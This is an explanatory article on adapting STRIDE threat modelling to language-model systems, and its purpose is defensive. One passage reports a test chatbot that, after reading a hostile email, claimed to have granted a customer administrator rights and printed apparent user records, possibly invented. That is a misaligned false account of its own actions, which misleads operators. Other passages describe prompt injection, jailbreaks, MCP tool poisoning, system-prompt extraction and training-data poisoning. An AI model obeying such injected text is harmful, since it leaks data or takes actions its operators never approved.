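# STRIDE threat modelling for edge AI devices, multi-tenant AI systems and locally hosted language models

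## What STRIDE is and how a threat model is built

STRIDE is a checklist for finding security threats in the design of a computer system. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer draws the system and asks which of the six could happen at each part of the drawing. This is a form of threat modelling, which means studying a drawing or description of a system for weaknesses, ideally before it is built.

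Microsoft developed STRIDE for the software it sold in the late 1990s, mainly operating systems, office programs and servers. Engineers now apply it to AI systems too, including small devices that run a model on their own chip, servers that share a model among many customers, and language models that people run on their own computers. The procedure carries over fairly well, but some of its assumptions fit these systems poorly, mostly those about who controls the machine.

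### The six threats

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced STRIDE in *The threats to our products*, published in Microsoft's internal journal on 1 April 1999, and urged every product team to use it during design. The memo stayed inside the company for more than a decade. Adam Shostack, who later ran Microsoft's threat modelling programme, called it revolutionary in Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE* because nobody before had given the search for threats a structure. Experts of the time, including Shostack, thought hard about a system and published what they found. STRIDE's list of categories let other people find some threats themselves.

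Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is anything that could happen to the system and have a bad effect. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what someone does to exploit the flaw. For example, the possibility that a stranger could read a customer's file is a threat, a missing access check is a vulnerability, and the request that fetches the file is an attack. STRIDE helps people identify threats, but someone still has to look for the vulnerabilities in the code.

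Each STRIDE category is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, November 2006), an article for software developers, pairs each category with the property it violates. *stride chart* (Shostack, 2007) adds the short definitions that Microsoft used for teaching. The examples in the last column apply these definitions to an AI service.

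| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating a person, machine or program | A rogue program poses as the company's model server and collects prompts |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | Someone swaps the model file on disk |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A user denies having sent a request |
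| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | One customer reads another's prompts |
| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or degrading the service | A flood of long prompts ties up the server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without permission | An ordinary user runs an administrator's commands |

Repudiation gives newcomers the most trouble. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), written by the research organisation MITRE and the industry consortium MDIC with funding from the US Food and Drug Administration, suggests looking for places where money or legal liability depends on who did what. The categories also overlap. If a patient uses a flaw in a web portal to read everyone's records, that is both elevation of privilege and information disclosure. MITRE and MDIC advise picking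 a label that is good enough and moving on, which seems right, since the labels exist to remind people of threats to consider. Several researchers have since proposed changes to the six categories for machine learning.

### From a drawing to a list of threats

Shostack later organised the procedure around four questions and refined their wording between 2006 and 2014. The team answers "What are we working on?" with a drawing and uses STRIDE to answer "What can go wrong?" It then chooses countermeasures by asking "What are we going to do about it?" and finishes with "Did we do a good job?" People often rephrase these questions, which Shostack (2024) argues against in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. Asking what "we are building" suggests that the team must analyse the entire product, including parts finished years ago. Asking how to fix a problem rules out accepting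 it. One variant has caught on anyway. The last question in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is whether the job was "good enough". Shostack, a co-author of the manifesto, grants that this suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of part: outside parties (people and systems beyond the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (any place where data rests), and the flows between them. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parts that different people control or that deserve different degrees of trust. Hernan and colleagues give some rules of thumb. Data has to come from somewhere, so every store needs a writer and a reader. A process must carry data from a person to a disk. Anything across the boundary should appear simply as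 an outside party, because an attacker there need not use the team's software or follow its protocols.

MITRE and MDIC add that a trust boundary records an assumption and should appear in the diagram even where no legitimate data crosses it. This matters for any device a stranger can pick up.

With the drawing done, the team goes through it part by part. Certain threats tend to fall on certain kinds of part, and a method called STRIDE per element turns this into a table:

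| Part | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Data store | | ✓ | logs only | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

An outside party gets two entries, spoofing and repudiation, because the team cannot see inside it and can only ask whether it is who it claims to be and whether it could later deny what it did. A data flow gets three, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, because someone can alter the data, read it or cut it off. If the data misleads its recipient, that threat belongs to the receiving process. Sources disagree on whether data stores should have a repudiation entry. Hernan and colleagues (2006) gave them none. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) added one for logs, because a person who can delete a log can deny what it recorded. MITRE and MDIC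 put a question mark in place of the entry.

According to Shostack, the table grew out of an unpublished analysis in which Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard went through known security flaws, some from Microsoft's own files and some from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It covers the sort of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and Shostack expected other organisations to extend or replace it. Given that history, there is no particular reason to expect the table to be complete for a system built around a trained model.

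Another approach is to apply the six STRIDE categories to each of a device's entry points. *Five Steps to Successful Threat Modelling* (Marisetty, 2019), a guide from the chip designer Arm, does this for a smart speaker. A stranger who gives the speaker a voice command is spoofing its owner. If the stranger gets past the voice check and places an order, that is elevation of privilege.

Every threat then goes into a threat register, together with the assumption it rests on, the countermeasure and its status. Gaps in the register can point to missed threats. In MITRE and MDIC's example of a fictional ankle monitor that gathers data on stroke risk, the first round of brainstorming yields six threats against the device, but none under repudiation or information disclosure. Running code can suffer all six kinds of STRIDE threat, so those two categories are worth checking again.

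For each entry, the team can eliminate the threat by removing the feature that causes it, mitigate it with a control, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. Shostack prefers a redesign to a standard control, a standard control to a home-made one, and any of these to acceptance. Many teams also score each threat's severity to decide which to address first. MITRE and MDIC worry most about risks that are transferred without the recipient being told. For example, a manufacturer who tells hospitals to connect a device only to "a secure network" transfers the risk to them without saying what they need to defend against.

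Finally, the team checks that the diagram still matches the code, that it has considered every category for every part, and that every threat has a response.

Hernan and colleagues reported that in nearly every case at Microsoft the method turned up a design problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. This is testimony from people who ran the programme, with no comparison group, and they conceded that nobody has a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. More fundamentally, they conceded that parts that are safe individually may be unsafe together, because joining them often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Their example was a system never meant for the internet that someone later connects to it.

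### What a language model server consists of

To use the checklist on a language model, an engineer has to know what to draw. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Running the model requires an inference engine, a program that loads the weights into memory, takes in a prompt and computes the answer. vLLM and SGLang are engines for servers, and llama.cpp runs on a wide range of hardware, including home computers.

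The engine reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. This takes a lot of computation, but *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the same opening text always gives the same result. Engines therefore keep the keys and values in a KV cache and reuse them when a new request begins with the same words. If a company puts two pages of standing instructions in front of every question, the engine can process those pages once and reuse the results for later questions.

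Size is the other practical problem. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes, more than most home computers can spare. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which usually reduces quality somewhat. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) ran two quantised models, one with 14 billion weights from a file of about 9 gigabytes (roughly five bits per weight) and one with 9 billion weights from a file of 5.6 gigabytes. llama.cpp supports quantisation from 1.5 to 8 bits per weight.

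Models in this form are commonly distributed as GGUF files. The llama.cpp project introduced the format in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' catalogue of file formats. A single file holds the weights, a description of the model and the data the engine needs to split text into tokens. This is convenient for users, but it also lets an attacker replace all three by replacing one file.

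### Thirty-three questions about a small chat service

Suppose a firm gives its staff a chat assistant. A user types into a web front end, which passes the prompt to an inference engine and writes the exchange to a chat log. The engine loads its weights from a model file. The diagram has one outside party, two processes, two data stores and four flows: user to front end, front end to engine, model file to engine, and front end to log. Each flow counts once, even if an answer travels back along it. One trust boundary encloses everything except the user.

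The table gives 2 questions for the user, 12 for the two processes, 3 for the model file, 4 for the chat log and 12 for the four flows, for a total of 33. Most take a minute to answer, but a few are worth more thought.

*Can someone tamper with the model file?* Yes, if anyone besides the administrator can write to its folder. The engine would load a substitute normally, and the staff might notice nothing. A sensible countermeasure is to compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, before each start and compare it with a copy of the original hash that the administrator keeps elsewhere. The register should also note the assumption that the original download was genuine, because the hash is no help otherwise.

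A user can easily deny having sent a prompt if the log holds only times and text. To make denial harder, the firm can record the account behind each entry and keep the log where users cannot alter it. But the log then links names to prompts, so a thief would gain more from it, and the firm needs to protect it better against information disclosure.

*Can someone read the traffic between the front end and the engine?* Both sit inside the trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues say a strict theorist would not worry about such a flow, because the firm trusts everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathise with both and suggest checking that the boundary is where the diagram puts it, then giving the flow less attention than an exposed one. Here the answer depends on whether the two programs run on the same machine. If they do, the threat model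 should record that assumption, because every prompt would cross the office network if the firm later moved the engine to a separate computer with a better graphics processor.

*Can someone deny service to the engine?* A few colleagues could do it even by accident, by pasting in very long documents at the same time. The front end can limit the length and number of requests, but this only works if nobody can reach the engine any other way.

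None of the 33 questions covers the KV cache, because the drawing does not show it separately from the engine. In the notation that MITRE and MDIC use, shared memory is a data store, so the engineer can draw the cache as its own store, with a flow to the engine. This raises the total to 39 questions, and one of the new ones is whether a member of staff could learn from the cache what a colleague had typed. An engineer who has never heard of the cache will not draw it, and so will miss this question.

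Real diagrams are larger. Shostack put the typical range at Microsoft at 10 to 150 parts, which can mean several hundred questions, so teams often begin with whatever crosses a trust boundary. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on a complete STRIDE-per-element analysis of a healthcare assistant that uses a language model. The threats were of three kinds: ordinary cyberattacks on the platform, attacks on the trained model, and conversations that manipulate the model into harmful behaviour. The researchers placed them along eight security boundaries and treated every flow across a boundary as a possible entry point for attackers.

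### Who holds the machine

Kohnfelder and Garg ended their memo with a list of threats that software could not fully address. Security software typically assumed that no attacker had physical access to the computer, and it could do very little about a rogue administrator. The Windows 95 family did not protect one user's data from another's, and on many personal computers everyone had full administrative rights. These were residual concerns in 1999, but they are close to central for AI systems, and which of them matters most depends on where the model runs. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models on a user's device, on a company's premises and with a cloud provider, and treats whether users share one model as a separate design choice.

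Edge AI runs on or near the device that gathers the data, such as a drone, a heart monitor or a factory sensor. The customer usually owns or at least possesses the hardware. The manufacturer often owns the model and may want to keep its weights secret, even though every unit sold contains a copy. The attacker might be a thief, a competitor who buys a unit in a shop, or someone who finds a crashed drone. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of access. At the lowest level, an attacker can only choose the device's inputs and observe its outputs. The higher levels are control of the device's software, physical possession of the device, and access to a laboratory that can open the chip. The paper's main scenario assumes that the model's owner and the release process are trustworthy, and the paper treats stolen signing keys or a compromised supplier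 as a separate problem.

In a multi-tenant system, the provider owns the hardware and often the model, though a tenant may bring its own model. The attacker can be another tenant, who has a valid account and doesn't need to break in, or a dishonest administrator at the provider. Moia and colleagues note that a separate copy of the model for each user can be safer but may cost more, so there is a strong incentive to share one. Tenants may also share a KV cache. In the multi-tenant deployments that *Governing the KV Cache* describes, the engine looks up stored results by the text alone, regardless of which tenant sent it.

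With a locally hosted model, the user or the user's employer owns the hardware. The model is usually made by someone else and downloaded from a public site. Prompts do not have to reach a cloud provider, which is much of the appeal. Ibrahim and colleagues consider three remaining attackers: another program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension; a client with a valid login to the model server; and a supplier who provides a malformed model file. They exclude attackers who already control the operating system.

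Hernan and colleagues recommend merging similar parts that lie within a single trust boundary, which keeps a large diagram readable. This rule can do harm when the system is a locally hosted language model. A user who thinks of a home computer as one trusted place will be tempted to stretch the rule and merge the chat application, the engine, the log and the browser extension into one box, which leaves little to analyse. Ibrahim and colleagues draw four boundaries inside that box: where the engine loads the model file, where prompts sit in memory, where applications save them to disk, and where several clients share one server.

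## Proposals to adapt STRIDE to machine learning

People who apply STRIDE to AI disagree about whether its six categories are enough. Some keep them unchanged, while others redefine them for trained models or add a seventh. Adam Shostack keeps STRIDE as it is and adds a separate list for the parts of a system that involve a language model. The proposals differ most over prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data.

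### What a trained model changes

Microsoft now thinks that AI breaks some of the assumptions behind threat modelling because models are nondeterministic, tend to follow instructions, and increasingly have tools and memory (*Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide from February 2026).

Because a nondeterministic model can produce different outputs from the same input, an attack that fails ten times in testing may still succeed later. Nondeterminism also affects how teams rank threats. Many teams multiply impact by likelihood, but in a service with users worldwide, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft proposes ranking threats by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

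Instruction-following is a deeper problem. Ordinary software treats untrusted input as data, but a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Its training also makes it likely to comply with requests, so a sentence in a document can work as a command.

An agent is a model that can call other programs, store information and start tasks by itself, so the effects of one bad decision can spread through several components before anyone notices.

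Of the three, instruction-following causes the most trouble for STRIDE. Nondeterminism mainly complicates testing and scoring, and tools and memory add more parts to the diagram, which the method can handle. But in a data flow diagram, flows carry data and processes run code, whereas text sent to a language model may contain data or instructions. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly, which combines instructions, history and retrieved documents, as a separate security boundary. In the small chat service described earlier, that step would be hidden inside the front end.

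### Keeping the six categories

The argument for leaving STRIDE unchanged is that its categories describe what goes wrong, so a new way of causing harm does not necessarily need a new category. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an assistant send a customer's file to a stranger, that is information disclosure, which STRIDE already covers. Keeping the existing categories also makes it easy to analyse the model together with the logins, folders and networks around it, where many of the problems are ordinary.

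In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied STRIDE to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services, and then publish for anyone to use. The researchers identified five channels through which data enters or leaves: conversation, files, the network, commands that run in a sandbox, and logins to other services. They then asked what could happen under each STRIDE category if the developer, the user or both were malicious. They found 26 attack vectors, with at least one in every category. They validated 19 of these fully or partly in real-world settings and left some of the others untested to avoid harming the platform.

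In one example, a user asks a custom GPT to correct a tax form. The GPT fixes the grammar but also changes a digit of the social security number (tampering) and secretly sends the data elsewhere (information disclosure). Checking for repudiation also showed that the sandbox had a different identifier in each conversation, even for the same user, so investigators could not use the identifier to link commands to a person. Analysts who worked only from a list of famous AI attacks would probably not have checked this.

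STRIDE fits worse when the developer and the user are both malicious, because it has no natural category for a system that harms other people by doing what its users want. Tao and colleagues classify a GPT that supplies malware to a willing user as tampering, although nobody has changed anything without permission and the victim is a third party who does not appear in the diagram.

Tao and colleagues' table has no separate entry for prompt injection. It lists a user's extraction of the developer's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, under information disclosure. They mention the underlying weakness only in the discussion, where they observe that the platform does not separate instructions from data. They compare the platform to the von Neumann architecture, in which programs and data share one memory, and suggest moving towards the Harvard architecture, which keeps them apart.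 They did find the general flaw, but the six STRIDE categories do not seem to have led them to it.

A better diagram can make up for some of this. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a post by the security consultant GTKlondike for the AI Village community, applies ordinary STRIDE to a diagram with three trust boundaries, which separate the model from outside sources of text, from the functions it can call and from private data. The post treats the model's output as untrusted, like its input, because anyone who can influence the input may control the output. It also says data stores must enforce their own access rules, since a language model has no concept of authorisation. These valuable conclusions come from where GTKlondike drew the boundaries and did not require a new STRIDE category.

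However, GTKlondike treated the model as finished and so left out attacks on its training data. A team that trains its own model needs to include them.

### Redefining the categories

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents a method for such teams. The method starts from assets because an attacker may corrupt training data long before there is a running system to diagram. Assets are the datasets, algorithms, parameters and other things that a project produces while developing a working model.

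The people responsible for each asset first write down what it should do and what it must not do. They note which other assets it depends on, then list the ways it could fail, with causes and effects. Labelled training data, for instance, fails if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or flips enough labels. This part of the method comes from failure mode and effects analysis. A security analyst then works out which security property each failure would violate and matches that property to a STRIDE threat.

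For this to work, the properties need definitions that make sense for a model. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, also adapt all six categories, but they rewrite the threats themselves. (Mauri and Damiani call their method STRIDE-AI too. The 2026 paper does not cite them.)

| STRIDE threat | Mauri and Damiani: what should hold | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz: what the threat becomes |
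|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The output verifiably came from the model | Impersonating a trusted model service |
| Tampering | No unauthorised party can change or add to information that the model uses or generates | Poisoning the data or the model |
| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Losing the ability to trace an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Reconstructing training data through repeated queries |
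| Denial of service | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from noise | Exhausting resources with expensive requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Bypassing the model's safety rules |

Some of Mauri and Damiani's definitions change what an analyst would look for. Under their definition of availability, a server that replies instantly with nonsense has failed, so an attack that ruins the model's answers can count as denial of service. Their test for the confidentiality of training data is more formal. It compares a model trained on a dataset with a second model trained on the same dataset after one entry has been swapped for a random one. The dataset is confidential if an observer can learn no more about the original entry from the first model than from the second, whichever entry was swapped. A nearest-neighbour model,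 which answers each query by finding the closest training example and copying its label, fails this test badly because the deployed model contains the training set, so file permissions on the original dataset would not prevent the leak.

Their worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Logger cards at each station sign the sensor readings and send them to the energy company, which adds labels and passes the data to a separate platform to train the model. In the threat tree for tampering with training data, the analyst can cross out the branch in which an attacker injects false readings, because the readings are signed. An attacker could still flip labels, since the company adds them after the cards have signed, and a team that recorded only "training data is signed" in its threat register would have missed this threat.

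Someone with remote access could also move the model's computation from a GPU to a CPU. This would double the response time, so the predictions would arrive out of date. Mauri and Damiani call this tampering, although it harms availability. They score its severity at 5.2 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for tampering with the training data and 4.0 for spoofing. The scores come from DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Mauri and Damiani concede that such ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, so these small differences are weak evidence that one threat is more severe than another.

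The method includes tables that match each type of asset to its threats, but they need careful reading. The row for raw data lists spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege but omits tampering, even though one of the known attacks in the same row involves stealthily modifying raw data. The tables also have no entry for prompts, which is understandable in a paper from September 2022 but a serious gap for anyone analysing a chatbot.

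Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapted STRIDE with chatbots in mind. Their most interesting change is to treat a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, as elevation of privilege. This is defensible because the developer set limits on what users could get the model to do, and a user who removes those limits gains an ability without permission.

Some of their other replacements are too narrow. If information disclosure means reconstructing training data, it no longer covers a stranger reading the chat log, and if spoofing means impersonating a model service, it no longer covers someone using a stolen password. A team would still need ordinary STRIDE for the rest of the system.

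They tested the framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read emails from customers. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a fairly small model. They tried 50 hostile prompts of five kinds, three times each, and 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped the emails in tags that identified them as emails, the success rate fell to 15 per cent.

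This large improvement is weak evidence for the framework, because the experiment measured the countermeasures and nobody analysed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE to see whether it would have led to them as well. The paper does not explain why direct jailbreaks fell from 70 to 10 per cent when the changes it describes concern text from retrieved documents and emails. It also reports no test against an attacker who knew about the tags. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that one sandbox and one model are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

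Defining every jailbreak as elevation of privilege also obscures whether the attacker gained any privileges. In one test, the chatbot read a hostile email and then said it had granted an angry customer administrator rights. It also printed what looked like user records. The paper describes this as the model carrying out the commands, but its account of the set-up mentions no tool for changing accounts and no connection to a user database. The model may therefore have made up both the change and the records, in which case the attacker gained some alarming text but no privileges.

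*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, false material planted in an agent's memory or context, unsafe use of tools, and manipulation of the agent's reasoning. The best argument for adding it is that a team that sees an empty row labelled A will notice that it has not yet thought about the agent. The paper also describes software that drafts threat models from diagrams.

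Each of the original six categories is defined by the security property that fails, whereas A is defined by the kind of system under attack. A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak a file therefore belongs under both A and information disclosure. This overlap is tolerable, but A only indicates where to look and gives little guidance about what might go wrong. Bandara and colleagues did not test whether analysts find more threats with the extra category.

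### A second list beside STRIDE

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), published in July, is a list of eight threats that a team uses together with STRIDE. The name is an acronym of the threats, and the team asks a question about each threat for every language model in the diagram.

| Threat | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone make the model follow instructions in the text it reads? |
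| Hallucination | What happens if the model invents more than we expected? |
| Anthropomorphisation | Are we treating the model as a person with intentions or a conscience? |
| Non-explainability | When must we explain an output, and to whom? |
| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or by design? |
| Over-reliance | Which decisions are we leaving to the model? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we done the usual security work? |
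| Biases | What biases does the model have, and can we accept them for this use? |

Shostack's diagram shows where each list applies. In it, a client calls a product's front end, which uses llama to run a model whose weights come from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. STRIDE covers the whole diagram, and PHANTOM-B covers only the front end and llama. A swapped weights file is therefore a tampering threat under STRIDE, while a confident but false answer to a customer falls under hallucination in PHANTOM-B.

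The white paper is for teams that use a model, whether on their own hardware or through a provider, and leaves out threats to those who train one. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* separates training a model, operating a downloaded one and calling someone else's, because each carries different risks. Teams should therefore rarely need to choose between PHANTOM-B and Mauri and Damiani's method. A team that downloads a finished model cannot repair its training data, but it can consider what it knows about the data when choosing a model.

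PHANTOM-B is strongest on failures that need no attacker. A model may invent a reference, or rank men above women for a job, without any impersonation, tampering or theft. None of STRIDE's six properties has failed in the usual sense. GTKlondike argues that hallucination is a known limitation to plan around and should not count as a vulnerability. That may be right, but teams still have to plan for it, and PHANTOM-B prompts them to do so.

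Microsoft's guide includes bias and over-reliance, though whether they belong in a security review is debatable. A security team may object that it has neither the expertise nor the authority to judge a hiring tool's fairness, and that adding a question to a checklist doesn't change this. The item on missing security engineering, which Shostack calls a catch-all, is also odd. In practice, the team has to return to STRIDE and the rest of its security work to address it.

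There is little evidence that PHANTOM-B works. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says a team can apply it in under an hour and mentions validation with large cloud companies and banks, but he gives no results from that validation. The white paper rates the list as easy to learn and low in detail compared with its rivals, which seems fair, but the rating is the designer's own.

### Where prompt injection belongs

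Shostack illustrates prompt injection with an expenses system that lets a language model approve claims. An employee submits a bill for an expensive hotel with a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve such expenses than to argue with loyal staff, and the model approves the claim.

This attack is hard to classify under STRIDE. Spoofing seems wrong because the employee used the right account. Tampering is doubtful because the claim arrived exactly as the employee wrote it. Elevation of privilege fits best because the employee obtained an approval that only a manager should be able to give. But if a similar story had persuaded the model to reveal a colleague's claims, most people would call it information disclosure.

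The published proposals disagree in much the same way. Another study, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), examines the protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. A server sends the assistant a description of each tool it offers, and the model uses these descriptions to choose a tool. An attacker can hide instructions in a description, a form of prompt injection called tool poisoning.

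| Source | Place of prompt injection | Suggested countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | No entry of its own; theft of the system prompt is information disclosure | Separate instructions from data; let users limit what a GPT may do |
| GTKlondike | A weakness at the boundary between outside text and the model | Distrust the model's output; restrict the data and actions it can request |
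| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Elevation of privilege | Strip markup; mark retrieved text |
| Bandara and colleagues | A new category for agents | Filter inputs; check stored context; control access to tools |
| Huang and colleagues | Tampering | Check tool descriptions; limit permissions; isolate tools; show users what the model sends |
| Shostack | A question of its own, outside STRIDE | None, by design |

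The study by Huang and colleagues also shows how uncertain it can be to sort threats into STRIDE categories. They list 57 threats, classing 22 as tampering, 16 as information disclosure and only one as repudiation. They class "Tool Name Spoofing", in which a malicious tool has a name similar to a legitimate tool's, as tampering. Yet they class "Tool Shadowing" as spoofing, though it also involves a malicious tool masquerading as a legitimate one. The two threats seem too similar to justify different categories.

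Huang and colleagues also classify remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine, as tampering. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* describes the traditional view, in which an anonymous attacker who gains the powers of a local account has elevated their privilege. Huang and colleagues count over-reliance on a model's answers as tampering too, though it can happen without anyone altering anything.

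Huang and colleagues mostly took threats from published lists and gave each one a STRIDE category, so they used STRIDE to sort threats that other people had already found. The single repudiation entry may only mean that the lists contained little about logging.

A threat's STRIDE label does not show how serious it is. Huang and colleagues score prompt injection at 50 out of 50, tool poisoning at 46.5 and "Advanced Tool Poisoning" at 21.5, although all three are classed as tampering. They describe their scoring as subjective.

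The label could affect how a team responds to a threat if the team looks up countermeasures by category. The usual protection against tampering is a hash or a digital signature. This helps if an attacker alters a tool description after the user has approved it, but not if the description was malicious from the start. Similarly, a signature on a hostile email only proves that the attacker wrote it. Elevation of privilege is a more useful label because it leads the team to consider what an outsider could do with the model's permissions.

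The controls recommended in these proposals do not closely match the STRIDE categories they assign to threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify prompt injection as elevation of privilege, but their fix cleans and marks the input and removes none of the model's permissions. Huang and colleagues classify it as tampering and recommend limiting permissions, among other things. People who already understand the attack seem to choose similar controls whatever they call it.

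Experiments by Huang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven assistant programs, all but one of which used the same underlying model. All four attacks succeeded in Cursor, a code editor. None fully succeeded in Claude Desktop, although one worked in part. Protection ranged from almost complete to none, even though the threat had the same STRIDE label throughout. It is less clear which control made the difference. Five of the seven programs, including Claude Desktop, did not check tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues credit Claude Desktop's resistance largely to the model's refusals, but Cursor was running the same model.

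Shostack responds to the dispute by saying that PHANTOM-B's items are "prompts, rather than categories". They should lead a team from a general kind of threat to specific instances in its own system, some of which will not fit neatly into any item. STRIDE can be used the same way. In its older post, Microsoft warns that STRIDE's categories are only rough classifications.

However, the list a team uses affects which threats it finds. Engineers who have never heard of prompt injection are unlikely to think of it when they read the word "tampering". PHANTOM-B and ASTRIDE's extra category help mainly by naming the attack, but lists that do this go out of date faster. Shostack says that PHANTOM-B reflects how people build and deploy systems in 2026, while STRIDE has lasted since 1999 partly because its categories are so general.

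Once a team has found a threat, the controls around the model matter more than what the threat is called. Shostack considers prompt injection currently unsolvable, and takes a successful attack as a sign that the designers relied on the model to detect unsafe input. Microsoft also assumes that the model will sometimes misinterpret its input, and tries to limit the damage with minimal permissions, human approval for irreversible actions and checks on anything that leaves the system.

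For the expenses system, a useful entry in the threat register would record that the text of a claim can influence the model's decision and that the model's approval is final. The countermeasure could be a fixed rule, outside the model, that sends any claim above the company's policy limit to a manager. The rule works equally well whether the threat is classified as tampering or elevation of privilege.

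## One set of threats scored for four kinds of deployment

A threat's severity score depends partly on where the model runs, because that affects what access an attacker needs. In their September 2025 review, Moia and colleagues drew 52 threats from 198 papers and reports and gave each a general score. They then applied STRIDE to four typical systems and rescored the risks for each one.

| System | Set-up | Risks listed | Highest CVSS score |
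|---|---|---|---|
| Model built in-house | A company trains a chatbot's model on its own premises, using public data | 6 | 8.9, for an attacker who poses as a supplier of development software |
| Chatbot on a device | A ready-made model serves one user, with no access to tools or the internet | 9 | 6.4, for privilege escalation and theft of local data |
| Application on a shared cloud | A model writes code to solve a user's problem, and the application runs it | 14 | 7.1, for remote code execution |
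| Agent on device and cloud | An assistant takes voice commands, reads the device's sensors and sends the data to a central model | 11 | 7.5, for theft of the sensor data |

### STRIDE without a diagram

Moia and colleagues keep all six STRIDE categories and define each for language models. Spoofing means posing as a user, developer or administrator to misuse the model. Tampering covers training data, retrieved documents, the model's inputs and outputs, and the configuration of the machine it runs on. Denial of service includes wasting a service the victim pays for. Elevation of privilege means gaining control of the model or the system's resources.

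Repudiation changes the most. It now covers any attack that goes undiscovered because logging or authentication is missing or inadequate. One risk in the device table reverses the usual meaning, because an attacker poses as a user, who then cannot prove that someone else sent the malicious requests.

The definition of information disclosure is too narrow because it covers only what the model memorised in training or can retrieve. It leaves out a stranger reading a user's chat history. The tables include that threat, so they are a better guide than the definitions.

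The review's tables attach each risk to a whole system and often give it several STRIDE letters. By contrast, Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), started from a diagram with 33 data flows, seven processes, five outside parties and four data stores. They had to classify the model as either a data store or a process, and chose process because treating it as a data store would not have prompted them to consider spoofing or elevation of privilege. The review's method doesn't require that kind of decision, and its tables don't show which part of a system needs the countermeasure.

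### How a CVSS score is built

FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, builds the base score from exploitability, which reflects how easily an attacker can use a flaw, and impact. Moia and colleagues used version 3.1, in which the analyst answers four questions about exploitability and each answer has a fixed weight.

| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on a network 0.85; on a neighbouring network 0.62; on the machine itself 0.55; physically at the device 0.2 |
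| Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | No 0.77; yes 0.44 |
| What privileges must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; an ordinary user's 0.62; an administrator's 0.27 |
| Must someone else take some action? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

The analyst then rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as high (0.56), low (0.22) or none (0). If the damage stays within the part of the system that one security authority controls, the formulas are:

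Exploitability = 8.22 × the four weights multiplied together

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the damage spreads further, a different formula applies and the score is usually higher. Scores below 4 are low, those from 4 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9 or higher are critical.

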